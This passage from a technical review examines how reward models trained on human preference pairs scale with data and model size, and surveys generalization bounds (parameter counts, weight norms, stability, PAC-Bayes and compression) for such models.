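The *objective* tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. They cover programming, mathematics, science, general knowledge and following precise instructions. On these tests, the trend depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six sets. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one set of programming problems and on following instructions, but its loss rose on another programming set and on graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion-parameter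 model improved consistently across the six sets.

The *subjective* tests consist of Chatbot Arena votes, ratings by trained annotators from HelpSteer2, and GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness. On these tests, loss levelled off early or rose at every model size. The models with 7 and 72 billion parameters were about equal, but the smallest model clearly differed from both.

Label noise partly explains this contrast, but it can't explain why loss rises. Log-loss can fall only a little below the level of guessing when labels are noisy, and much further on tests with correct answers.

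Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to style. They measured how strongly a model's choices correlated with response length and the amount of formatting, such as headings and lists. On held-out StackExchange pairs, people somewhat preferred longer answers. The models' scores favoured length more strongly, but this bias shrank with more data and more parameters. An early model would then score higher than a better-trained one on a test whose labels favour longer answers.

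To separate the effect of style from the rest, Wang and colleagues predicted the test labels from the reward difference together with differences in length and formatting. Adjusting for style hardly changed the results for the trained annotators, but it changed them a great deal for the Arena votes and GPT-4's judgments. After the adjustment, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's judgments, where it was slightly worse. Loss still did not fall with more training data. Overconfidence does not explain this, because the calculation also rescaled each model's rewards to fit the test labels as well as possible. Style therefore explains why size seemed not to matter, but not why more data did not reduce the loss. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the other judges also differ in ways the study did not measure.

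The StackExchange pairs show why progress is slow. When the preferred answer was the longer one, models ranked 82% of pairs correctly very early in training, and their accuracy hardly changed afterwards. When the preferred answer was the shorter one, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Nearly all the later improvement thus came from exceptions to the rule that longer answers are preferred, which the models had learned at once. If human preferences contain many such exceptions, each rarer than the last, one would expect a logarithmic curve.

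The largest model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, while the gradient, which sets the size of each update, rose sharply and fell back. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and believe the model had found a more general way of representing preferences. The drop happened only once, in one run, about 240 updates before the end. A change in the data mix or a training instability might look similar.

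Forum training helped when the models were then trained on ordinary preference data. Accuracy on Arena votes, adjusted for style, rose by 0.6 to 1.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 0.8 to 1.9 points for the largest model. These gains are small for 15 million forum pairs. Without forum training, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 63.3% accuracy on the Arena votes after training on 7,000 carefully annotated pairs from HelpSteer2, and 63.2% after training on 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

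### Curated data and judges that reason

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, put more effort into selecting the pairs. They gathered 40 million from public sources, and human annotators checked a small part of them under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools. Language models, guided by those human labels, then judged further pairs that resembled the ones the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds the team had about a million pairs, and automatic filtering extended the collection to 26 million.

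Even the smallest of the resulting models, with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted 65.3% of Arena votes, compared with 64.2% for two earlier reward models with 70 billion parameters. Better data can evidently make up for a hundredfold difference in size. It is less clear how much of the gain came from data selection, because the amount of data and the underlying language models also changed. Liu and colleagues credit both the quantity and the quality of the data.

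Liu and colleagues also report results for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Two 32-billion-parameter versions of one such system, RM-R1, scored 73.0% and 69.8% on a benchmark labelled mainly by GPT-4, well below the 81.2% of their own 8-billion-parameter model. On a benchmark with subtle errors and deliberate variations in style, the better version of RM-R1 scored 83.9%, compared with 82.6% for their model. Written reasoning seems to help more when a judge can work out which answer is right than when the label reflects a general preference.

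The benefit of size follows the same pattern. The table compares the scores of small and large models trained by the same method. The scores come from two parts of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, one made up of Arena votes and the other of answers that a program or answer key can check. The first row leaves out forum training and adjusts both scores for style. The last row is for J1, another reasoning judge in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The last two columns show the average gain per doubling in model size.

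| Reward models | Parameters | Arena votes | Checkable answers | Votes, per doubling | Answers, per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 800,000 pairs | 7 to 72 billion | 66.2 to 68.1% | 68.3 to 73.5% | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Liu and colleagues, 26 million pairs | 0.6 to 8 billion | 65.3 to 70.6% | 68.3 to 75.1% | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |
| J1 | 8 to 70 billion | 60.3 to 66.3% | 59.2 to 72.9% | 1.9 points | 4.4 points |

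All three methods gained more from model size on checkable answers than on votes. On votes, the method in the first row gained 0.6 points per doubling, close to the 0.5 in Bai and colleagues' formula despite different language models and annotators. The other two gained two to four times as much on votes as the first, so no single rate fits all three.

### Labels from a model instead of people

Some researchers replace human annotators with a large model, which removes disagreement between people and makes new labels cheap. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories. It agreed with the site's votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts as labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate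 than judges that answered directly, although their training also differed.

For a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, they report accuracy during training. It started at 59.7%, reached 68.7% after 150 updates and 82.3% after 300. Each update used 16 prompts, so the second half of the run added almost 14 points with only 2,400 more. That is a far steeper curve than anyone has measured on human labels. The absence of human disagreement is one likely reason. But the run was also very short, and a judge that is still learning what the task requires may improve quickly whatever the labels. The method of training mattered as well: when the researchers taught the same model to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, it reached only 64.7%. (The most accurate judge was not the most useful one. The version from update 250, with 79.2% accuracy, did better as a training signal for a story-writing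 model.)

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the amount of data much more widely, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled the comparisons, and its score, the gold reward, stood in for true quality. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They varied the number of candidate responses and measured the highest average gold reward that the chosen responses reached.

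This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, but the square root of the number of comparisons explained only 80%. The pattern held when the researchers added random noise that changed a third of the labels. The experiment measured gold reward rather than pairwise accuracy, so it doesn't directly confirm Bai and colleagues' formula. But it suggests that inconsistent annotators are not the only cause of slow returns, since returns were also slow when every label followed the gold reward exactly.

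### What a bound has to reproduce

The effect of model size fits poorly with any bound that counts parameters. In the Occam's Razor bound with equal weight on every setting of the parameters, the complexity term grows with the square root of the number of parameters. It grows 63-fold between Anthropic's smallest and largest models, while the error rate falls by almost 6 points according to the fitted formula. Such a bound could still hold for every model, but it would rank them in the wrong order.

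A 52-billion-parameter language model has also learned much more from its pretraining text than a 13-million-parameter one, and may need to change less to become a good reward model. A complexity measure that counts only how much training on comparisons changed the pretrained network could therefore fall as models grow. None of the experiments separates the effect of pretraining from the effect of parameter count.

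On human labels, a bound should allow for accuracy gains of about one percentage point per doubling of the data over the range researchers have tested. Whether standard theoretical rates do so depends on how many pairs are close. But no single rate fits every test. As Wang and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model, its loss fell on one set of programming problems and rose on another. A bound computed from the weights and the StackExchange pairs alone would be the same for both sets.

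## Bounds from parameter counts, weight norms and stability

The oldest generalization bounds are almost uninformative for a reward model whose weights have all been fine-tuned. For a network with 7 billion parameters and 160,000 preference pairs, the simplest bound on the gap between training and test error is about 209, although the gap cannot exceed 1. Several refinements give even larger values. The bounds become informative only when the developer freezes the network and trains just the last layer.

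### Guarantees for every function at once

Uniform convergence means limiting the gap for every function in a class simultaneously, so the guarantee holds whichever function training selects. The Occam's Razor bound does this for a finite list of candidates. For infinite classes, theorists usually measure richness by Rademacher complexity. Flip a fair coin for each of n training pairs and let σᵢ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The complexity of a class F is then

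ℜ(F) = average, over samples and coin flips, of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) that any f in F reaches.

Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best function in a class can follow random coin flips. A class with one function has a complexity of zero, because the coin flips average out. Suppose instead that f is the difference between two responses' scores and lies between −4 and 4, and that the network can memorize any set of labels. Then, for any sequence of flips, some function in the class outputs 4 for every head and −4 for every tail, so the complexity is 4.

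Ackermann and colleagues derive their bound for reward models from this quantity. Let G be the largest gap, over all functions in the class, between training log-loss and expected log-loss. Replacing one training pair changes the average loss by at most C/n, where C is the largest possible loss, so G also changes by at most C/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's beyond simple averages, then limits how far G can exceed its expected value.

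To bound the expected value of G, the proof introduces a second sample of n pairs from the same source and compares the losses on the two samples. Swapping the i-th pairs of the two samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so a coin flip can decide each swap. These flips introduce the random signs, and the expected value of G is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. The log-loss never changes faster than the score difference it depends on, so the complexity of the losses is at most ℜ for the score differences.

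The trained model has the lowest training loss in the class, so its expected loss exceeds the best model's by at most 2G. Together these steps give the bound from the first section, 4ℜ + C√(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

For the class that can memorize any labels, 4ℜ is 16, while the log-loss never exceeds 4.02. If annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, a perfect predictor's log-loss is only 0.082 below that of guessing, so ℜ would have to be about 0.02 or less for the bound to be useful.

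Most theorems about ℜ concern networks that score one input at a time, but they extend easily to pairs. The best match between the coin flips and a set of score differences is at most the sum of the best matches for the preferred responses' scores and for the other responses' scores, so the complexity of the differences is at most twice that of the scores. The two responses in a pair may depend on each other, as long as the pairs are independent.

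### Counting parameters

For a class with p adjustable parameters, standard bounds on the gap between training and held-out error rates grow roughly as √(p/n), where n is the number of preference pairs. With 7 billion parameters and 160,000 pairs, √(p/n) is about 209. A reward model with 70% accuracy is 20 points better than chance, and reducing √(p/n) to that margin, 0.2, would take 175 billion pairs.

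Even this calculation is generous. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They show that a transformer with W parameters, L layers and inputs of T tokens (words or pieces of words) has a VC dimension of at most the order of L × W × log(TW). Their proof treats the network as a set of switches. Once every switch is set, the output is a polynomial in the weights, and such polynomials can produce only a limited number of label patterns, by a known bound. With 32 layers and 2,000 tokens, replacing p with this dimension raises the 209 to about 6,500, ignoring constants.

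Yang and colleagues also construct transformers whose VC dimension nearly reaches this limit, so no proof could lower it much. They assume that each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions, and they leave out layer normalization, a standard component that rescales the signal between layers. The usual, smoother form of attention could make the VC dimension larger. But VC dimension describes the hardest possible data, and human preferences are presumably easier.

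A different learning rule can reduce the dependence on size. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) compares two idealized learners. The first picks any transformer that fits the training data, and the number of examples it needs grows with the parameter count, which is roughly the number of layers times the width squared. The second tries random weights until some fit. If a much smaller network could do the task, many settings of the large network's weights behave like the small one, so the random search tends to find a simple solution.

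For a 32-layer network of width 4,096 and a task that a 4-layer network of width 64 could do, the main term in the formula drops from 537 million to 9 million. But for both learners, the formula also includes a vocabulary term, which is 131 million with 32,000 tokens. The theorem also assumes that the small network produced every label. Preference labels contain noise, so the random search would end only when it found a network that had memorized the noise.

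### Weight norms

Norm-based bounds depend mainly on the size of the weights rather than their number. *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Trauger and Tewari, 2023) explains that in a parameter-counting bound, the matrix dimensions multiply the result and the weight sizes appear only inside a logarithm. A norm-based bound reverses these roles, so a huge network with small weights could in principle have a small bound.

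Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, derived a generalization bound for transformers using covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within ε on all the training inputs. If the logarithm of this number is at most K/ε², the Rademacher complexity is roughly √(K/n) for n training examples, and K replaces the parameter count in the bound. For a linear function, K is the squared length of the weight vector times the squared length of the inputs, times a logarithmic factor.

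Attention averages over the positions in a text with weights that add up to one, so the error in the output depends on the largest error at any position rather than the sum of the errors. This is why the bound of Edelman and colleagues depends on the length of the text only through a logarithm.

Trauger and Tewari also removed the logarithm, but the gain is small. For 160,000 texts of 2,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it lowers the bound by roughly a fifth if everything else stays equal. But one version of their bound also changes the norm, using the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries. When the entries are all about the same size, that sum is 64 times the norm that Edelman and colleagues use.

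Leaving out constants and logarithms, this version for a network with L layers has the form

gap ≲ B × B_x × B_w × (L_σ × B_c × B_v × B_QK)^O(L) / √n.

Here B is the largest sum of absolute entries in any weight matrix, and B_x is the length of the input vectors. B_w is the length of the final weight vector, which in a reward model is the scalar head. L_σ is the steepest slope of the activation function, the nonlinear function between matrices. B_QK, B_v and B_c are spectral norms, which measure the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. B_QK is for the matrices that determine attention, and B_v and B_c are for those that transform the content.

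The product arises because an error in a low layer passes through every layer above it, and the bound assumes each layer amplifies it as much as possible. In the detailed theorem, each layer multiplies the error by L_σ × B_c × B_v × (1 + 4B_QK), which is 5 even if every norm is 1. An error in the first of 32 layers passes through 31 more, so the bound multiplies it by 5³¹, or about 5 × 10²¹. Dividing by √160,000 = 400 and setting the other norms to 1 gives a bound of about 10¹⁹, compared with 209 from parameter counting.

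Trauger and Tewari trained a one-layer transformer on 300 sequences of zeros and ones, where the label was the majority value at nine fixed positions. As the sequences grew from 20 to 200 digits, neither the generalization gap nor the total size of the weights showed a trend. This result supports the claim about sequence length, but the experiment doesn't test the dependence on depth because the model had only one layer. They did not calculate the bound for a trained language model.

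### Newer bounds for transformers

*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) removes the exponential growth with depth. Its bound depends on the singular values of each weight matrix, which are the amounts by which the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. After training, one can choose separately for each matrix whether to measure its overall size, its rank (the number of directions it does not flatten to zero) or something in between. With rank as the measure, the bound depends only logarithmically on the amount of stretching. If every matrix has width N and rank r, the main term is √(rLN/n), again omitting constants and logarithms.

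With full rank, r equals N and the term becomes √(LN²/n). LN² is the number of weights in one matrix per layer, so the term again depends on the parameter count. For 32 layers of width 4,096 and 160,000 pairs, it is 58 at full rank and 7.2 at rank 64. Even if every matrix had rank 1, which is far too low for a working language model, it would still be 0.9.

Sakai and Imaizumi compared the main term of their bound with the corresponding term from Edelman and colleagues on small published versions of BERT, an early transformer. Their term grew more slowly with depth and width. Rank gave the lowest value for every matrix in every network, so the bound never used the intermediate measures. They say the absolute bounds are probably vacuous, and they could not compare them with real generalization gaps because the published networks came without training losses. Their theorem also leaves out several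 standard parts of a transformer, such as the connections that let a signal bypass a layer.

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) instead improves the rate, with a bound on excess risk that shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n. The proof uses a variant of Rademacher complexity that penalizes functions for large values. But the faster rate helps only when the number of examples n exceeds the complexity measure. If that measure were the parameter count p, replacing √(p/n) with p/n would increase the value from 209 to 43,750.

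### Bounds written for reward models

The theorem by Ackermann and colleagues applies directly to reward models, but it leaves ℜ unevaluated. In their language-model experiments, they trained reward models on 278,496 pairs and measured how well the resulting chatbots performed, but did not calculate the bound. A second version of the theorem covers training pairs reweighted to resemble a later chatbot's responses. In this version, the largest weight multiplies both the complexity term, 4ℜ, and the confidence term, which depends on δ.

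Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, prove a similar result for simulated robots. The preference pairs are short stretches of movement, and only 100 of them have labels. The method generates further pairs with a learned simulator and labels them with the reward model itself, keeping those on which three copies of the model are confident and agree. With N pairs in total, the theorem states that

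expected loss ≤ training loss + ηΩ + 4ℜ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)),

where η is the share of wrong labels among the generated pairs and Ω is the largest possible loss.

With only the 100 labelled pairs and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.41, more than half the log-loss of guessing. Adding 10,000 generated pairs reduces it to 0.04. But if a tenth of the generated labels are wrong and Ω is 4, the second term adds 0.40, which cancels the gain. This calculation is optimistic, because the last term's form is meant for a loss between 0 and 1 and pairs that pass a confidence filter are not a random sample. The paper uses the theorem to argue for careful filtering and gives no value for ℜ. Its reward models are small, but each still has tens of thousands of weights to fit to 100 labels.

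Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use algorithmic stability instead of covering a whole class of functions. Stability measures how much the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. If no single example matters much, the model cannot have fitted the peculiarities of its sample very closely, so its performance on the training data is a fair guide to its performance on new data.

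Their theorem assumes a linear reward, a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. It also assumes feature coverage, meaning that the features of any new response lie almost entirely in directions the training data already contain, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Under these assumptions, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√n, a rate that does not depend on the number of features.

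The bound still depends on the number of features through its constant, which contains the largest variance of the features in any direction divided by the square of the smallest positive variance. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, their variances add up to at most 1. With 4,096 directions, the smallest variance is then at most 1/4,096, so the ratio is at least 4,096. For 160,000 prompts, 95% confidence and a true reward whose weight vector has length 1, the theorem then gives a bound of at least 190 on a quantity that lies between −9 and 9.

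Li and colleagues checked the rate in simulations with 24 and 32 features, where the shortfall did shrink in proportion to 1/√n. They did not evaluate the bound for a language model. Even there, it would not measure a reward model's accuracy, because the theorem assumes the true rewards are known and concerns how well the chatbot does on new prompts. They also mention that, for networks that learn their features, standard stability bounds get worse as training continues.

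### A linear head on frozen features

Suppose a developer leaves the language model exactly as pretraining left it and trains only the scalar head. The network then supplies d fixed features for each response, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. With d = 4,096 and n = 160,000, √(d/n) is 0.16, the first figure in this family below 0.5. Constants and logarithms still matter, though. A textbook VC bound on the gap is

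√(8(d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))/n),

which comes to 1.05 here.

The norm-based version is tighter here because the head has only one layer, so there are no norms from several layers to multiply. If the head's weight vector has length at most B_w and the features of two paired responses differ by a vector of length at most B_z, then ℜ is at most B_w × B_z/√n, whatever the number of features. Setting B_w × B_z to 4 keeps the score differences between −4 and 4 and gives ℜ ≤ 0.01. In the bound by Ackermann and colleagues, the complexity term is then 0.04 and the confidence term 0.027. With 95% confidence, the trained head's log-loss is within 0.067 of the best that any head of length at most B_w could achieve on these features.

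That is slightly less than the 0.082 gap between guessing and perfect prediction when annotators split 70 to 30, so the bound is somewhat informative. However, it limits only the estimation error. If the frozen features contain little about what people prefer, even the best head may do little better than guessing.

This result does not hold under full fine-tuning, because the proof needs features that do not depend on the training labels. If training also adjusts the layers below the head, the class includes every head on every set of features the network can produce, and the bound must cover all 7 billion parameters again. A developer could fine-tune the network on half the pairs, freeze it, and retrain the head on the other half. The bound would then hold with n = 80,000 and a value of 0.095, but only in comparison with other heads on the same features. Using those 80,000 pairs as a test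 set instead would measure the finished model's accuracy to within half a percentage point.

### Larger models have larger bounds

The table repeats the main calculations for a network with 70 billion parameters, still with 160,000 pairs. Unspecified constants are left out.

| Main term of the bound | 7 billion parameters, 32 layers, width 4,096 | 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
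| Parameter count, √(p/n) | 209 | 661 |
| VC dimension (Yang and colleagues) | 6,500 | 34,000 |
| Norms, all set to 1 (Trauger and Tewari) | 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁵² |
| Full rank (Sakai and Imaizumi) | 58 | 183 |
| Linear head on frozen features, √(d/n) | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Measured error moves the other way, since larger reward models are usually more accurate.

The mismatch arises because Rademacher complexity is a maximum over the functions a network can represent, so it cannot fall when that class gains members. A larger network can usually reproduce a smaller one with its extra weights set to zero, so its class contains the smaller network's. Limits on the norms could reverse the trend only if larger networks had sufficiently smaller weights. For a linear head with a fixed Euclidean norm, the norm-based bound stays constant as the number of features grows.

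A bound that falls as models grow has to depend on something other than what the architecture could represent. Zhu and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe how training had changed the weights. They set aside VC dimension and Rademacher complexity because both grow with the number of parameters.

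## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

A compression bound depends on how many bytes it takes to describe what a model has learned, regardless of its parameter count. It can give a useful guarantee for a network with billions of parameters if the change made by training can be described very briefly. For a reward model trained on 160,000 preference pairs, a guarantee within 10 percentage points of the training accuracy requires a description of less than 600 bytes. Nobody appears to have published a computed bound of this kind for a model of human preferences, but results on related tasks indicate what one would look like.

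### From Hoeffding's inequality to a count of bits

Take a single reward model h, fixed before anyone collects the n training pairs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its training error is misleadingly low:

P(true error ≥ training error + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

To cover every model that training could have produced, the proof gives different candidates different margins. Each candidate h has a weight P(h), as in the Occam's Razor bound from the first section, and may exceed its margin with probability P(h) × δ. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to P(h) × δ and solving for t gives

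t(h) = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The bound follows because the chance that at least one candidate exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is at most δ.

The weights are still open. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, favour models with short descriptions. Suppose a fixed program turns strings of bits into models, and h has a string of C bits. A weight of 2^(−C) would be natural, but the weights of strings of every length would add up to more than 1. Each string must also mark where it ends, which adds a term of 2 ln C. The result is

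true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The square root is the penalty for complexity. When the string lists 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the penalty is in the hundreds, as before. But the string can be any description that reproduces the model, and a shorter one gives a smaller penalty. Trying many settings adds little to the penalty, because recording which of 1,000 settings worked best takes only 10 bits.

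A penalty of 10 percentage points corresponds to a model description of about one bit for every 35 training pairs. If a model ranks a share 1/2 + g of its n training pairs correctly, the bound beats chance when C ln 2 < 2ng², where C is the description length in bits. The quantity 2ng² is also roughly the space, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), saved by using the model's predictions to compress the n labels. So the bound beats chance only if the model's description and the compressed labels together take less space than the raw labels. With 160,000 pairs and 70% accuracy, the saving is about 19,000 bits, and the bound is vacuous if the description is longer than that.

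### Pretrained weights as the prior

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single model with a distribution Q over models, such as the trained weights plus random noise, with a new model drawn from Q for each comparison. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes the KL divergence of Q from the prior P, a measure of how different the two distributions are. If Q puts all its probability on one model, the KL divergence equals ln(1/P(h)). Spreading Q out helps when small changes to the weights hardly affect the predictions, because it can lower the KL divergence without adding many errors. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds for handwritten digits were PAC-Bayes bounds.

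If P and Q are normal distributions centred on weights w₀ and w, with the same standard deviation s for every weight, the divergence is

KL = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2s²).

The prior can be centred on anything chosen without the training pairs, including pretrained weights, because pretraining finished before the comparisons were collected. The bound's complexity penalty then depends only on how much training on preferences changed the weights, so the language model's 7 billion parameters do not in themselves loosen the bound.

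The condition is still strict. With 160,000 pairs and a penalty of 10 points, the distance between w and w₀ can be at most about 80 times s. In a model with 7 billion weights, a typical weight can then move by about a thousandth of the noise it can tolerate. The prior is also valid only if pretraining did not include the preference data. This requirement is violated if, for example, the preference labels come from forum votes and the model was pretrained on pages that include the vote counts.

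To test how much pretraining helps, Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, one pretrained and one with random initial weights, on two yes-or-no tasks and computed a compression bound on the error of each. For judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the bound was 35.3% with pretraining and 71.7% without. For judging whether a sentence is grammatical, it was 38.9% with pretraining and 53.4% without. Both copies have the same architecture, so the difference comes from pretraining. The scaling experiments on reward models could not separate the effect of pretraining from that of size.

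These are the computed bounds closest to the reward-model case, but they are weaker than they appear. About 63% of the question pairs differ in meaning and about 70% of the sentences are grammatical, so always giving the more common answer produces errors of only 37% and 30%. Only the first bound beats this baseline, and only narrowly. For preference pairs, the right baseline is 50% if the order of the responses is random, because neither answer is then more common.

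### From image classifiers to language models

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) computed the first such bound for a large practical task. They compressed an image classifier and guaranteed an error of at most 96.5% over 1,000 categories, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

Lotfi and colleagues adapted compression bounds to language models with two changes. They counted each document as one example, because words in a document depend on each other. They also mixed the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which caps the otherwise unbounded log-loss. To shorten the model's description, they combined low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with a fixed random projection. LoRA writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, and the projection generates the entries of those matrices from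 a much shorter list of trainable numbers. They rounded these numbers to a few levels and compressed them.

A compressed GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a loss bound of 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for guessing. The bound stayed about the same, or improved slightly, for compressed models with up to 849 million parameters. But compression made the 124-million-parameter model much worse. Its measured loss was 10.5 bits per token, compared with 4.35 after ordinary training, and it wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary model had a bound of 70.8 bits per token.

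Later work by Lotfi and colleagues avoided most of this damage by counting every token as an example. They used Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that allows each example to depend on earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, rounding a finished model's weights compressed it enough for a meaningful bound. At 2 bits per weight, the bound on next-token error was 47.5% for LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters and a worse 58.3% with 70 billion. Both models wrote good text. The bound covers new next tokens in contexts from the dataset, but not new contexts.

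In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used about 20 training tokens per parameter at every model size, so the number of bits needed to describe the model, per training token, stays constant. They also proved an inequality that accounts for the measured variation of the loss. As models grew, their loss varied less from token to token and rounding their weights raised the loss less, so the bound improved. In a typical case, the bound was about 1.8 nats above a training loss of 2, compared with 11 for random guessing (a nat is 1.44 bits).

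Reward models are far from those conditions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 160,000 pairs has about 44,000 parameters per pair, while Finzi and colleagues' models had 0.05 parameters per token. The change from fine-tuning must therefore be tiny, as in the earlier GPT-2 work, but fine-tuning starts from a model that already processes and generates text well.

### A computed bound for verifiable rewards

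Zhu and colleagues computed bounds under much the same constraints. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks where a program can check the answer, and used no learned reward model.

They first trained a teacher with an ordinary LoRA adapter (a set of trained changes added to the frozen network). Then they trained a student to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on answers the student had written. The student used TinyLoRA, which builds the change to each weight matrix from fixed random matrices and just 16 trainable numbers, for a total of 3,984 numbers across 249 matrices. They rounded these numbers to five levels and compressed the result to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. For programming and general knowledge, more than 80% of the numbers were rounded to the same level, near zero.

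The teacher adds no penalty to the bound, because the proof covers every candidate regardless of how training found it. A developer can therefore search with a large model, and the penalty depends only on the small one. When the researchers trained the student directly on the task instead, the bound dropped by an average of 15%.

The bound must also account for random word choice, since the same model may answer a prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Zhu and colleagues draw random numbers in advance and add them to the scores of the possible next words, so that picking the highest total reproduces ordinary sampling. Each answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model, and Hoeffding's inequality covers the randomness in both the prompts and the word choice. They used 64 answers per prompt and estimated training accuracy from a sample of 4,096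 prompts. Estimating from that sample adds 2.2 points to the penalty. The table shows the total penalty from their formula for each task.

| Task | Training prompts | Description, bits | Total penalty, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.4 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

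The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's, and the students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Some of the improvement may have been easy to describe. The database task, for example, rejects answers in the wrong format, and learning a format probably takes few bits. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter gave vacuous bounds on every task.

### A reward model in 600 bytes

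By the same formula, a preference dataset gives a useful bound only if the adapter can be described in few bits. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-parameter network has about 2.5 million parameters, or 20 million bits at 8 bits each. The table compares it with an adapter of 8,000 bits, which is about the size of Zhu and colleagues' largest adapter. A penalty of 1 means 100 percentage points.

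| Preference pairs | Description allowed for a penalty of 0.10 | Penalty for 8,000 bits | Penalty for 20 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 23 bytes | 0.63 | 31 |
| 160,000 | 574 bytes | 0.13 | 6.6 |
| 800,000 | 2.9 kilobytes | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 15 million | 54 kilobytes | 0.014 | 0.68 |

With 160,000 pairs, the allowance is about 4,600 bits, which is more than Zhu and colleagues needed for programming or general knowledge. But pretraining doesn't supply a reward model's scalar head, and for a network of width 4,096, even one bit per weight in the head would use most of the allowance. A developer could avoid needing the head by asking the language model which response is better and taking the difference between its scores for the two possible answers.

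Some evidence suggests that a heavily compressed reward model could stay accurate. Lotfi and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on number sequences and found that as they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models' recall of random sequences fell much faster than their recall of sequences that followed a rule. If reward models behave the same way, compression should remove memorized label noise first. The StackExchange experiment suggests the opposite, because most of the later improvement there came from exceptions to the preference for longer answers, and a long list of exceptions may not fit into 600 bytes.

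Suppose a reward model with 70% accuracy kept 84 to 97% of its 20-point lead over chance after compression. It would rank 67 to 69% of pairs correctly, and with a penalty of 10 points its guaranteed accuracy would be 57 to 59%. That is better than chance, but a language model that has not trained on the pairs could have a better guarantee. It has no learned weights to describe, so its penalty on 160,000 pairs is just 0.3 points. In Frick and colleagues' comparison, an ensemble of general-purpose language models predicted Arena votes slightly better than the best reward model did. Fine-tuning that adds a 10-point penalty has to raise accuracy by more than 10 points to improve the guarantee, and gains that large are rare on noisy human labels. Zhu and colleagues had more room for improvement because their base model did badly on some tasks.

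With 15 million pairs, the penalty for an 8,000-bit adapter falls to 1.4 percentage points. If an adapter that small retained most of the accuracy, the bound would be tight. The bound would apply only to new pairs from the same forums, and the true penalty would be larger because several pairs can come from one question.

A compression bound also covers only the compressed model. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, point out that it may be uninformative about the original. They propose a bound for the unmodified network, which they calculate by dividing the input space into regions and counting the training examples in each. For an image classifier with a measured error of 20%, their method gives an upper bound of 30%.

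However, their theorem can't hold as generally as they state it, because its computable penalty depends on the data and the regions but not on the network. A network that memorized every training image and misclassified all others would have a training error of 0 and a true error of 100%, yet the formula would guarantee an error of at most 30%. Any valid bound based on training error has to penalize memorization, and compression bounds do so through the length of the description.

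### A PAC-Bayes theorem for reward models

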